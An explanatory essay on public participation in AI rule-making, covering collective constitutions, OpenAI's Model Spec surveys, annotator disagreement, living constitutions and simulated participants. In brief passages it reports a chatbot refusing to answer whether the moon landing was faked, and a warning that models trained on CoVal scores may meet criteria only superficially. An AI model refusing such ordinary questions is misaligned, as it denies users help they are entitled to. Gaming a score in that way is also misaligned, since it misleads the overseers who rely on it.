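Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. In this kind of training, the model usually judges each pair of answers by a principle drawn at random, so it may favour a frank answer under one principle and reject it under another. The finished chatbot balances the principles in a way that no participant chose. The woman who receives threats and the man whose jokes keep disappearing could both vote for a chatbot that is as kind and as honest as possible, and still disagree about how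 it should handle difficult cases.

The researchers' 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution, also shaped the text. The researchers think the examples made little difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But at least nine appear almost word for word in the final constitution. This doesn't make the result illegitimate, since participants voted for these statements and might have written similar ones themselves, but it does mean that some of the overlap between the public's principles and the company's was there from the start.

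The examples left out of the 75 include two opposing positions on whether an AI should put the common good or individual liberty first. Others were that it should prioritise marginalised communities, or that it should protect free speech even when the content is offensive. Selecting for agreement tends to leave out the questions people most need decided.

The experiment's most hopeful finding was that participants were not very polarised. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed with a statement and the share who disagreed. The median was 0.25, the score for a statement with which 80 per cent agreed and 5 per cent disagreed, while 15 per cent passed. They see this as evidence of common ground across party lines. It may be, but most people will agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind. They also point out that people can share a principle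 and disagree about how to apply it.

### What the public's constitution changed

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the underlying text, the human ratings for helpfulness and the number of training steps. Differences between the models should therefore come from the constitutions, though chance may have played a part because there was only one model of each kind.

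The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts. The public's put more weight on objectivity, on impartiality and on being accessible to disabled people. It also described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour. Anthropic's drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while participants mostly seem to have used their own words. (One of their principles closely follows the first of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.)

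The models were about equally capable. On a broad test of knowledge and language, the public's model answered 72.3 per cent of questions correctly and the company's answered 72.4 per cent. On school mathematics, the public's model scored 85.6 per cent and the company's scored 85.2 per cent.

The models differed more clearly on a test of social bias. Some of its questions can't be answered from the text provided, which helps show whether a model relies on stereotypes. For example, a passage might mention a young man and an old man in a phone shop and ask which of them was confused by the phone. The public's model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, including age, religion and disability. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's principle on accessibility.

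Another test compared how the models and Americans answered opinion polls. Although the public's model followed rules chosen by Americans, it was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative than the company's for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers attribute this to the model declining more often to give an opinion, probably because participants had asked for impartiality. People may not want a chatbot to share their politics, so a poll-matching score is a poor measure of whether it follows their rules.

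The harmlessness result doesn't make clear which model the raters considered safer. Human raters talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred, and the researchers turned these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. The company's model scored 22 and the public's 0, each plus or minus about 9 points. Huang and colleagues discuss this in the text as a harmlessness score but conclude that people found the company's model slightly more *helpful*. Their table labels the same row "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning. The gap is small in any case, since a lead of 22 Elo points means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. The two models were too close to separate on helpfulness.

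The researchers also looked for differences in conversation. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists consider it real, while the company's model refused to answer. When they asked about legalising murder, the public's model was more likely to argue against it, and the company's model was more likely to decline the topic. These examples come from prompts that two of the researchers designed to bring out differences. The researchers had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution.

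### Ranking answers to difficult prompts

OpenAI started from examples of behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes its earlier pilot studies, in which about 1,000 people reviewed both proposed rules and the behaviour of models. OpenAI credited these studies with some changes to the Spec, but said they didn't yet reflect broad perspectives.

For the larger survey it published in August 2025, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could give their explanations in their own language. They didn't have to read the Model Spec.

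Staff decided what the prompts would cover, using invented requests related to parts of the Spec on which reasonable people might differ, such as fairness, empathy, erotica and political persuasion. For each prompt, a model wrote three answers meant to reflect different opinions about the ideal response, and GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot model, added a fourth. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's usual answers are too alike to reveal how people's values differ, and including deliberately varied answers partly avoids this problem. But someone who wanted an answer unlike these four could only describe it in the explanation.

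OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same answers accordingly, a system the company calls the Model Spec Ranker. On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time. Four answers make six pairs, so if OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, they agreed on nearly five of the six, compared with three for random ordering. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

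The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence for the Spec than it seems. The Spec leaves a good deal open, and OpenAI points out that developers had already trained the ranker, itself a model, on data about human preferences. Where the Spec was vague, the ranker may have matched the participants by relying on what people generally like. One way to check would be to have it rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement barely fell, most of the 80 per cent would come from the model.

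### Two ways of drafting a change

Knowing that people disagree with a rule doesn't tell anyone what the new rule should be. OpenAI tried two ways of drafting one.

In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the cases where participants and the ranker disagreed, and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranker then ranked the answers again under each proposed text, and the system kept the proposals that brought the ranker's results closer to the participants' rankings. OpenAI tried giving the model large batches of conversations, to find broad patterns, and single conversations, to find subtler points. The two versions produced much the same proposals. The weakness of this method is that it judges each proposal by how one particular model interprets it, and another model or a person might interpret the same words differently.

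In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted a change, and a reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported it, contradicted it or were unrelated to it. The researcher could notice things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But this method takes much more of a person's time, and OpenAI doubts it would work with many more participants.

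Turning public input into rules means generalising from people's reactions to particular conversations, and the same reactions can support different rules. Suppose most people prefer the answer in which the chatbot writes a persuasive leaflet for a city council candidate. They might want chatbots to help with any campaign, or only with local ones, or they might just have liked the leaflet. OpenAI acknowledges that the only way to find out is to go back to people and ask them about the proposed rule. It didn't do this with any of its final proposals, so it can't be sure that they match what participants meant.

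### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

OpenAI staff then reviewed the drafts and revised them by hand, taking into account the company's safety policy, changes already under way and risks that the survey couldn't reveal. The company distinguished clarifications, which make an existing principle easier to understand, from changes to the principles themselves, and it was less willing to alter the rules with the highest authority.

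OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces some of the outcomes. One adopted change clarified what political content users could already request. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or demographic group. The new wording allows content written for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the topic, politician or party.

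Participants also wanted changes that OpenAI rejected or deferred. Many favoured letting the chatbot tailor political content to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but deferred the change until it had done more research and built better safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account.

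OpenAI had a serious reason to refuse, because someone judging one request for a campaign letter has no cause to think about a party sending ten million letters, each based on what the chatbot knows about the voter. OpenAI likewise notes that participants considered erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot. But participants missed these risks because the study showed them one conversation at a time. The company could have described the risks and asked again. Some participants would probably have changed their minds, and if most hadn't, OpenAI could still have refused, knowing that it was overruling an informed opinion.

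For a follow-up study, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) were able to bring back 685 of the original participants, but had them rank more answers rather than review the changes to the Spec.

### Principles or examples?

Suppose a gay poet wants help editing a poem that contains a reclaimed slur, and the chatbot keeps replacing the word. In Collective Constitutional AI, he could submit a statement saying that the AI should leave reclaimed slurs alone. Other participants would see it unless a moderator rejected it as offensive. The statement would probably fail, since many people would pass on it and some would object to the slur itself. The surviving principles would tell the chatbot to be respectful, and it could follow them while still replacing the word.

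In OpenAI's survey, he could have addressed the subject only if staff had written a prompt about it. He could then have shown which answer he wanted and explained why, in far more detail than a one-line principle allows. But his ranking would have been one of about 17 for that prompt, and a researcher or a model would have decided what rule, if any, followed from the rankings.

People can set more of the agenda when they propose principles, and can say more precisely what they want when they judge examples. Neither method influences much beyond a chatbot's answers. A chatbot's constitution can do little about job losses, for example, which were the most common worry about AI in a later Anthropic survey of Americans, shared by 64 per cent.

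Staff had discretion in both projects, but at different stages. In Collective Constitutional AI, they wrote the examples, moderated, set the cut-off, and merged and reworded statements. The researchers then trained a model on the result without first asking whether the company liked each principle. They also published the votes and their code, so a critic can choose another cut-off and see which statements would have been included. OpenAI published its participants' responses too, but outsiders can't rerun its internal review. However, OpenAI's survey concerned the rules of a product that hundreds of millions of people use. The public's constitution governed an experimental model, which is easier to put fully under public control because nobody has to sell it.

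A better process could combine the two. Participants would propose topics, staff would write prompts about them, and participants would rank the answers. Staff would then draft rules and attach any objections, such as the risk of political targeting. Participants would vote on the drafts and then see how a trained model behaves under them. Huang and colleagues also suggest asking participants to judge particular cases. This would take several sessions per person, whereas each of these projects mostly relied on one.

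### What the companies have done since

OpenAI's follow-up focused on why people prefer an answer. In the 2025 survey, participants had also rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt, from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove unclear, contradictory or irrelevant criteria, which left about 15,000 for 986 prompts. They published these as CoVal-full and made a shorter version, CoVal-core, which keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

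The shorter core version is tidier but conceals disagreement among participants. One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. Some participants wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection, while others wanted it to stay neutral and non-judgemental. The core version includes neither preference. Under it, the chatbot should warn of the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business case for women leaders and not encourage men-only advertising.

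In CoVal-full, an answer earns credit for each criterion it meets. The credit equals the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of 8, it is worth 8 × 2 = 16 points. A criterion that a participant wrote is worth 8 points at the same rating, because only that participant rated it and the fourth root of 1 is 1. Giving more weight to wider support is sensible, but participants' own criteria had no chance to gain that support because nobody else saw them.

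To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs, because individual differences partly average out. The scores are accurate enough to show roughly where a model departs from a group's wishes, but not to predict what one person wants. Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as a tool for diagnosis and research, and warn that a model trained to maximise the score might learn to meet the criteria only superficially.

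OpenAI's revision of the Spec in October 2026 may make the survey's method harder to repeat. The company removed much of the detailed guidance on style, and Newsroom America reports that a new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what a person wants. Participants can rank four answers to a single prompt more easily than they can judge an answer that depends on months of someone else's conversations.

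When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from the 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI. But it hasn't let a public vote determine a whole constitution for its main models. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a text that explains at length why the company wants certain behaviour. Askell and colleagues say they wrote it primarily for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. A thousand people can't easily vote on an essay as they did on 275 single sentences, though they could vote on particular passages or on how it should apply to a set of cases.

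Anthropic has instead gathered opinions on AI more broadly. In *Societal Impacts*, it says it uses its research, including interviews with Claude users, to change Claude's behaviour and improve its products. It has held discussions with religious and cross-cultural groups and plans to talk to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next. In its national survey, 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts. The survey didn't ask anyone to propose or choose a rule for Claude.

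## Handling disagreement among participants

Some disagreement among raters is noise, because people misread posts, get tired or lack context, but people also judge words by their own experiences. A remark about headscarves may sound like small talk to someone who has never worn one and like a threat to a woman whom strangers have told to take hers off. Such a remark may have no single correct label. Organisers often treat disagreement as noise and average it away, but the makers of a filter can learn from it who would be hurt by each kind of mistake.

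### When raters disagree about offensive posts

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared how members of a targeted group and outsiders judged the toxicity of posts. They took 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups that often face abuse online, including Muslims, Black people and women. They also had a language model place many of the posts in short invented conversations, which brought the total to 6,822 items. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each item from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic). The 828 participants all lived in the United States. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the items.

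Outsiders usually judged posts more strictly than members of the targeted group did, particularly posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. With posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. A project therefore couldn't correct outsiders' ratings by raising or lowering them all.

The figure of 27.5 per cent probably overstates the difference between the groups, because each panel had only three people. If every rater, member or not, had an 80 per cent chance of calling a particular post toxic, two panels of three would still reach opposite majority verdicts about 19 per cent of the time. But chance alone wouldn't make outsiders consistently stricter about some groups and more lenient about others.

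Identity may also explain less than such comparisons suggest. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four datasets of harmful language, accounting for some raters being generally stricter than others. In the two datasets they analysed in full, with about 1,650 raters between them, no trait such as age, gender or ethnicity had a clear effect on its own. The wording of the posts mattered more, and a few traits mattered only in combination with it. In one dataset, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores.

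Chance and colleagues concluded from interviews with seven of their annotators that members of the same community can also disagree because they have had different life experiences. Knowing who wrote a post hardly increased agreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on whether to report a reclaimed slur was 0.18 if the author belonged to the targeted group and 0.15 if not.

A project should keep every individual rating and whatever raters are willing to disclose about themselves, and check whether more context would resolve a disagreement before attributing it to identity. In Suvarna and colleagues' study, adding a conversation as context reduced disagreement between group members and outsiders on posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups.

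### How a consensus score can hide a small group

Group-aware consensus, which multiplies the opinion groups' rates of agreement, can overlook people whom the software doesn't recognise as a group.

Suppose 1,000 people fall into two opinion groups of 500, and 88 per cent of each agree that a chatbot should reply in the national language unless told otherwise. The score is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.77. Now suppose that 20 members of the second group speak a minority language and all object, while the other 480 still agree at a rate of 88 per cent. Agreement in the second group falls to

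(0.88 × 480) ÷ 500 = 0.845,

and the score falls to 0.88 × 0.845, or 0.74. That is still above 0.723, the approximate cut-off in Collective Constitutional AI. The statement would enter the constitution although everyone in the minority had voted against it.

This calculation assumes that all 1,000 people vote on the statement, that nobody passes, and that the 20 objections don't change how the software draws the groups. In the real experiment, the average statement reached at most about one participant in seven, so only about three of the 20 would have voted on it. Even if everyone voted, the minority could grow to 33 people and still fail to stop the statement. But if the software had placed the 20 speakers in a third group of their own, the score would have dropped to almost zero. Their votes on other subjects would therefore have determined whether they had very little influence or a veto.

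Organisers could ask participants which languages they speak, if they are willing to say, and then list every statement that most of a small language group rejects. Because 20 people in one town may be easy to identify, organisers could report that a statement needs review without publishing the votes.

### Weights, separate defaults, several answers or more discussion

When organisers find a lasting disagreement, they can give more weight to the people most affected. In the example above, counting each of the 20 speakers' votes twice would lower the score to 0.715 and block the statement. Suvarna and colleagues go further and treat members' ratings as the correct answer when they train and test their own filters. Existing tools matched members' verdicts only 63.6 per cent of the time on average, and one of the new filters outperformed them all.

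Weighting works well when the affected people largely agree, as the 20 speakers do, but it can do harm when they don't. If six people who share an identity are split over the n-word, extra weight magnifies whichever view was more common among those who turned up, and a veto goes to whoever claims to speak for the rest. Organisers also have to decide who is most affected, and both the woman who receives threats and the man whose jokes keep disappearing have a good claim.

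A platform could instead set separate defaults for different communities, for example by allowing reclaimed slurs in a forum for gay users and removing them elsewhere. Chance and colleagues' results give this some support, because the three slurs followed different patterns that a single rule for all reclaimed slurs would not account for. When a post discussed the slur itself, the author's identity was more likely to change an annotator's verdict on the n-word, but less likely to change it on the f-word.

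Setting defaults by forum is difficult because posts from one forum can appear in another community's feeds, and the platform must then choose whose rule to apply. If the defaults followed people instead, the platform would need to know or guess who is gay, which is dangerous information in many countries. Letting readers choose what to hide avoids the guessing, but a woman who hides a post giving her address is no safer, because everyone else can still read it.

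A chatbot can also present several views. If a poet asks whether to keep a reclaimed slur, it could explain why some gay readers would welcome the word and others would hate it, then leave the choice to the poet. This suits questions about what to think, but much language technology has to commit to one option. A translation system must write *tu* or *vous*, and a filter must remove a post or leave it up. Presenting several views also requires someone to decide which ones are reasonable enough to include, and that may be what people were arguing about in the first place.

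The remaining option is further discussion, which may not settle the disagreement. In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) report in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* that, among participants who had chosen a side, support for resuming was 57.0 per cent at first, 59.3 per cent after presentations and study materials, and 59.2 per cent after a three-day session of discussion. Individuals may have changed their minds in both directions, but the discussion didn't produce a consensus.

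Hearing from opponents may still help people accept a decision they dislike. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, had 181 Americans vote on workplace policies such as a higher minimum wage. Some could also explore a display of other people's positions and listen to recordings of the experiences behind those positions. Those who used the display trusted the outcome more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and said they understood it better (by 0.77). Their support for the policies hardly changed.

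The researchers made every decision go against the participant who saw it because they wanted to study people on the losing side. Trust therefore rose even though votes had no effect on the result. A company could use the same display to make people content with a decision it had already made.

The best remedy depends largely on whether one decision has to bind everyone. A chatbot's tone can differ from user to user, so there is little reason to make a minority accept the majority's choice. A shared platform, however, needs a common rule on deleting content. Giving more weight to the views of people a slur targets seems fairer there than holding another round of meetings, as long as the platform also reports how divided those people were and sets a date for reviewing the rule.

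### Living constitutions

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose writing some disagreements into a model's constitution. They focus on national models with a public mandate, using Denmark as their example. Citizens would propose provisions and challenge existing ones, and a committee of developers and citizens would decide. Beltoft and colleagues admit that the citizens' input alone would mostly count as tokenism on Arnstein's ladder, since only the committee has authority.

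The committee marks a provision as settled if nobody has a material objection after discussion. A contested provision has a main wording and at least one minority wording, with a record of who proposed each and why. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a matter open, for example where the laws of two countries conflict, and the people who deploy the model decide what to do.

Most provisions should be settled, so the committee grants contested status sparingly. Whoever requests it must show that the disagreement has survived informed discussion, is shared by a constituency and not just held by individuals, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. The committee drafts both the main and minority wordings, because a minority could otherwise lose the argument through worse drafting. It reconsiders contested provisions at regular reviews and can adopt a minority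 wording as the main one, much as later courts sometimes adopt a dissenting judge's opinion. Outsiders can check whether the same community ends up in the minority every time.

Publishing the minority wording alongside the main one is more honest than publishing only the winning text, but it doesn't settle how the model behaves. Suppose the main wording tells a chatbot to replace slurs and the minority wording tells it to keep those that the writer's own community has reclaimed. The chatbot still has to respond to the gay poet's draft. Beltoft and colleagues leave this to be decided in training and deployment. The model could present both positions, follow the main wording except in settings where the minority one applies, or refer the matter to a person. A developer who always followed the main wording would keep the minority wording on record but never act on it.

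The criteria could also exclude real disagreements. The annotators who were split over the n-word all belonged to the community it targets, so a committee might conclude that they differed only as individuals. The 20 minority-language speakers would have to convince a committee that probably included none of them. If its 25 members were drawn by lot from the 1,000 citizens, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of leaving out all 20.

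### What the simulation of living constitutions can show

Beltoft and colleagues used a computer simulation to test whether people acting in bad faith could ruin the process. The simulation had 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Half the committee seats were reserved for developers, whom the researchers assumed to be honest, and the other half were filled by lot. Each proposed provision had a hidden label, harmful or harmless. Honest committee members voted correctly 85 per cent of the time, while bad-faith members voted for harmful provisions 95 per cent of the time. A run succeeded if at least 90 per cent of the adopted provisions were harmless.

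The process remained stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith. The 50-member committee then had an average of 37.5 honest members, the 75 per cent that Beltoft and colleagues give as their condition. The process held because a harmful provision needed 25 votes to pass and would get only about 17.5, from 15 per cent of the honest members and 95 per cent of the others.

The developers' seats provide much of this protection. The table below covers runs in which at least three-quarters of the citizens acted in bad faith, some by proposing harmful provisions and others by flooding the committee with false claims of disagreement.

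| Committee seats held by developers | Median share of adopted provisions that were harmless |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% |

A committee of only developers performs perfectly because the researchers assumed that developers are honest. Critics of company-written constitutions dispute that assumption, and Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that giving trusted members 75 per cent of the seats would reduce citizens' power.

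The simulation is more informative about workload. The committee could handle 20 items a round, and an average of 465 were still waiting after 100 rounds even when everybody was honest. A real minority could go unheard merely because the queue was too long. When bad-faith citizens made false claims of disagreement, the committee granted an average of only 46 per cent of the genuine claims, compared with 83 per cent when those citizens proposed harmful provisions instead.

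A simulation of this kind can't show how many people would act in bad faith, or whether developers would stay honest when a rule threatened their profits. The simulated members don't persuade or intimidate one another, and the bad-faith citizens don't coordinate. Real committee members may also share a prejudice and all misjudge the same dialect. Most importantly, each provision in the simulation is either harmful or harmless, and the citizens don't belong to separate communities. No simulated rule can therefore help one group at another's expense, so the simulation leaves out the conflicts that contested status is supposed to record.

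### AI agents as stand-ins for participants

Software could represent any number of people, not just the few who can sit on a committee. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this at Google DeepMind. An AI agent interviews a person about a topic and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while another agent drafts the policy.

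In the main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget between priorities in AI safety. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. On a separate questionnaire, being represented by an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. But in the direct discussion, participants talked only with AI agents. Asked to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among people, they were evenly split.

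Satisfaction is also a poor test of whether agents preserve disagreement. In an earlier trial, agents speaking for simulated people wrote policies in prose and agreed at the earliest possible round every time. The researchers switched to budgets because a fixed sum forces people to compete. In 5,947 further simulated discussions, agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence. People who learn to give such instructions could gain an unfair advantage, and 80 per cent of the human participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify people's input, not to replace it.

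Agents can also make different people sound alike. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, studied a public website where agents deliberate for their users. Opinions that agents wrote from stored profiles were more alike (average similarity score 0.745) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

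The best evidence in favour of simulated participants comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They gave a model two-hour interviews and survey answers from 1,052 American adults and asked it to predict each person's answers to other questions. It was right 72.8 per cent of the time. When people answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched their first answers 79.5 per cent of the time, so the model came fairly close to the practical limit. With only demographic details such as age and race, it scored 60.4 per cent, barely better than always guessing the most common answer (59.3 per cent).

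Even with the interviews, the simulated answers varied less than people's real ones and followed political ideology more closely. The interviews removed only about half of these distortions. The study was entirely in English, so it gives little reason to trust simulated answers for speakers of other languages.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results for simulations of individual Americans built from their answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, the average correlation between a simulation's answers and the real person's was only 0.20, and the simulations were less accurate for people with less education or income. Park and colleagues found that their combined interview and survey data largely removed those two inequalities, so a careful project may be able to avoid them, but it would need to interview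 the people first.

Most projects that want to save money would simulate participants from demographic profiles, which works badly even with models from late 2026. Jang and colleagues compared 640 simulated Koreans with national surveys and found that their answers differed from those of the corresponding groups by 29 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the simulation got the direction of the difference right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with ten ties. This is no better than chance, so a planner could not rely on it to find out whether older people were more worried than younger ones.

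Jang and colleagues also built agents from the records of people surveyed before the nuclear debate, giving each agent only its person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. After a simulated discussion, all six models produced a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel favoured resuming it. The agents changed their positions almost as much when they couldn't see what the others had written, which means that much of the apparent persuasion didn't come from other agents' arguments. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that a model reproduced the overall level of cooperation in a group experiment but not the variety of individual behaviour, so a simulation can get a group's total right and still leave out how its members differ.

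A demographic agent standing in for the 20 minority-language speakers would probably repeat what the model associates with people like them. An agent built from interviews might do better, but the interviewer could ask the speakers about the proposed rule directly. Agents may be more useful before a meeting, to suggest objections the organisers haven't thought of. Jang and colleagues see promise in this, though they had no way to test whether the agents' arguments were the ones real people would make. The organisers would still have to take the list of objections to the speakers and ask what was missing.

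## Checking whether participation had influence

A company can recruit the right people, prepare them well, record their disagreements, and still do what it had already planned. From outside, its project may look the same as one where participants changed the result, since both produce workshop photographs and acknowledgements. To tell them apart, someone has to trace what happened to the participants' requests and test the released system.

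### Participation-washing

Participation-washing means using consultation to make a project look legitimate without giving participants influence. Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned machine learning researchers against it in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They count work as a form of participation. People who label images for pay help build AI, and so does anyone who clicks on photographs to prove they aren't a robot. Much of this work happens without consent or pay. A company that advertised this work as participation could claim millions of participants who had no say in the project. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer a way to opt out and pay those who continue.

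Sloane and colleagues also describe two ways of involving people deliberately. In consultation, designers hold short sessions and make no lasting commitment. In "participation as justice", designers form long partnerships with communities, built on trust and mutual benefit. The researchers accept consultation where nothing more may be feasible, as long as organisers design it for the particular setting. They object to companies using the language of justice without the partnership.

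Participation-washing is easier when a company sells the same product everywhere. The company can consult speakers in one city, sell its filter in forty countries, and still advertise that it worked with "the community". Honest participation would need a new budget in each place. Sloane and colleagues also propose a searchable database of failed participation projects, which would be useful because organisers have little reason to publicise a consultation that changed nothing.

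Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind, show in *Power to the People?* that participation without influence is a much older problem than AI. In the 1920s, British colonial officials in Africa governed through local chiefs and used the chiefs' involvement to claim legitimacy. A French poster from May 1968 conjugates "to participate", starting with "I participate" and ending with "they profit".

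Another concern is that companies may take over the results of sincere projects. Masakhane's volunteers controlled their own work on African translation, but a company could build a product on their open data and come to be seen as the authority on those languages. Participants can therefore have real influence over a project without benefiting from it.

Birhane and colleagues add that the benefits of participation are hard to measure. Skills, confidence and social ties grow slowly, and a crude cost-benefit analysis may make worthwhile projects look wasteful. Influence over decisions is easier to check, because decisions usually leave a written record.

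### How much control projects share

Petti and colleagues quote a finding that most participatory AI projects inform or consult people but don't share control with them. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* by reviewing published papers. They searched a large computing library and the leading AI conferences for papers that combined terms such as "participatory design" with AI terms, and kept 80 that described designing a system with participatory methods. Two team members coded each paper for its goals, what participants could influence, who took part and how. The team also interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners who had written some of the papers.

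| What happened in the project | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The team collected preferences or values, for example in interviews | 68 |
| The team met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Participants had a say in the model, such as its inputs, goal or cut-off | 8 |
| The team involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
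| Community members took part from beginning to end | 3 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

All of these projects asked people about choices comparable to the message an abuse filter shows when it removes a post, but only one in ten asked about any choice comparable to the filter's cut-off for removal.

The zero in the last row partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. If participants had talked a team out of using AI, the team would probably not have published a paper on the AI system it designed. The sample also contains only published research, mostly from computing conferences, so it provides little evidence about companies that never write up their consultations. The sample dates from 2023, before most of the chatbot projects described in earlier sections.

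The interviews help explain the numbers. Many researchers wanted to share more control but had to meet company targets, publish quickly or finish within a semester. Often they could discuss only how to use AI, not whether to. Some replaced affected people with stand-ins, such as policymakers, or company employees from a similar background. One interviewee was "a little jaded" about companies' willingness to change course in response to what participants wanted.

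*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) describes an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects. The atlas includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so it can't be used to estimate how common such influence is. In these projects, people most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it. They took part less often in developing and training the model, which fits what Delgado and colleagues found.

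### Five questions to ask about a project

Averages don't reveal whether a particular project listened. An outsider can find out a good deal by asking five questions:

1. What could participants change, and what had the organisers already fixed?
2. What did participants ask for?
3. What changed because they asked?
4. What did the organisers refuse, and why?
5. Who could stop the project?

What participants can change often depends on when they are consulted. *The urban right to AI* points out that people who join after the goals and datasets are fixed have little power over the basic choices, and recommends that cities involve residents when they commission or buy a system. A hospital should ask patients about translation software before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another product or hire more interpreters.

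The organisers' list of participants' requests may be incomplete. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents about software that helps child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. The county said it had sought the community's input in various meetings, including six specifically about the project. Earlier research had recorded affected families' objections to the system, but no official document records that the county received, considered or rejected them. The county's later evaluation measured accuracy and racial disparities, which could not show whether it was wrong to treat poverty as a sign of risk. Participants should therefore keep their own minutes, or at least approve the organisers' version.

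Organisers can also record how a request affects a design. Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026), in *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, surveyed 30 residents of Los Angeles County about a proposed app that would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs. Seven of them also joined an online town hall. The app existed only as sketches, with no trained model. The researchers drew up a table linking residents' concerns to provisional design requirements and to the likely consequences of ignoring them. Anyone with the table could later check whether the finished app meets the requirements, though the table doesn't oblige anyone to meet them. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) observes that frameworks for responsible AI rarely bind a developer to act on a community's input. It proposes a "Participation Ledger" to record what people contributed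 and what influence it had.

Participants may request a change that a company would have made anyway. Suppose a panel makes 20 requests about a filter and the company adopts 15. If the company had already planned 12 of those changes, the panel can take credit for at most three. The company could show which changes it had already planned by giving its plans to an outsider before the panel meets.

Refusals are often more informative than adoptions, because a company can build a long list of adopted requests by accepting only the easy ones. After its 2025 survey, OpenAI explained why it wouldn't let its chatbot tailor political messages to particular groups, so people who disagree can at least dispute its reasons.

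The power to stop a project is the hardest kind of influence to fake. Te Hiku Media's language specialists could hold back a speech recogniser that mishandled northern Māori, but most community panels can only advise against a release. Participants can also resign, but this gives them influence only if the project needs them.

### The 2023 ranking of AI risks

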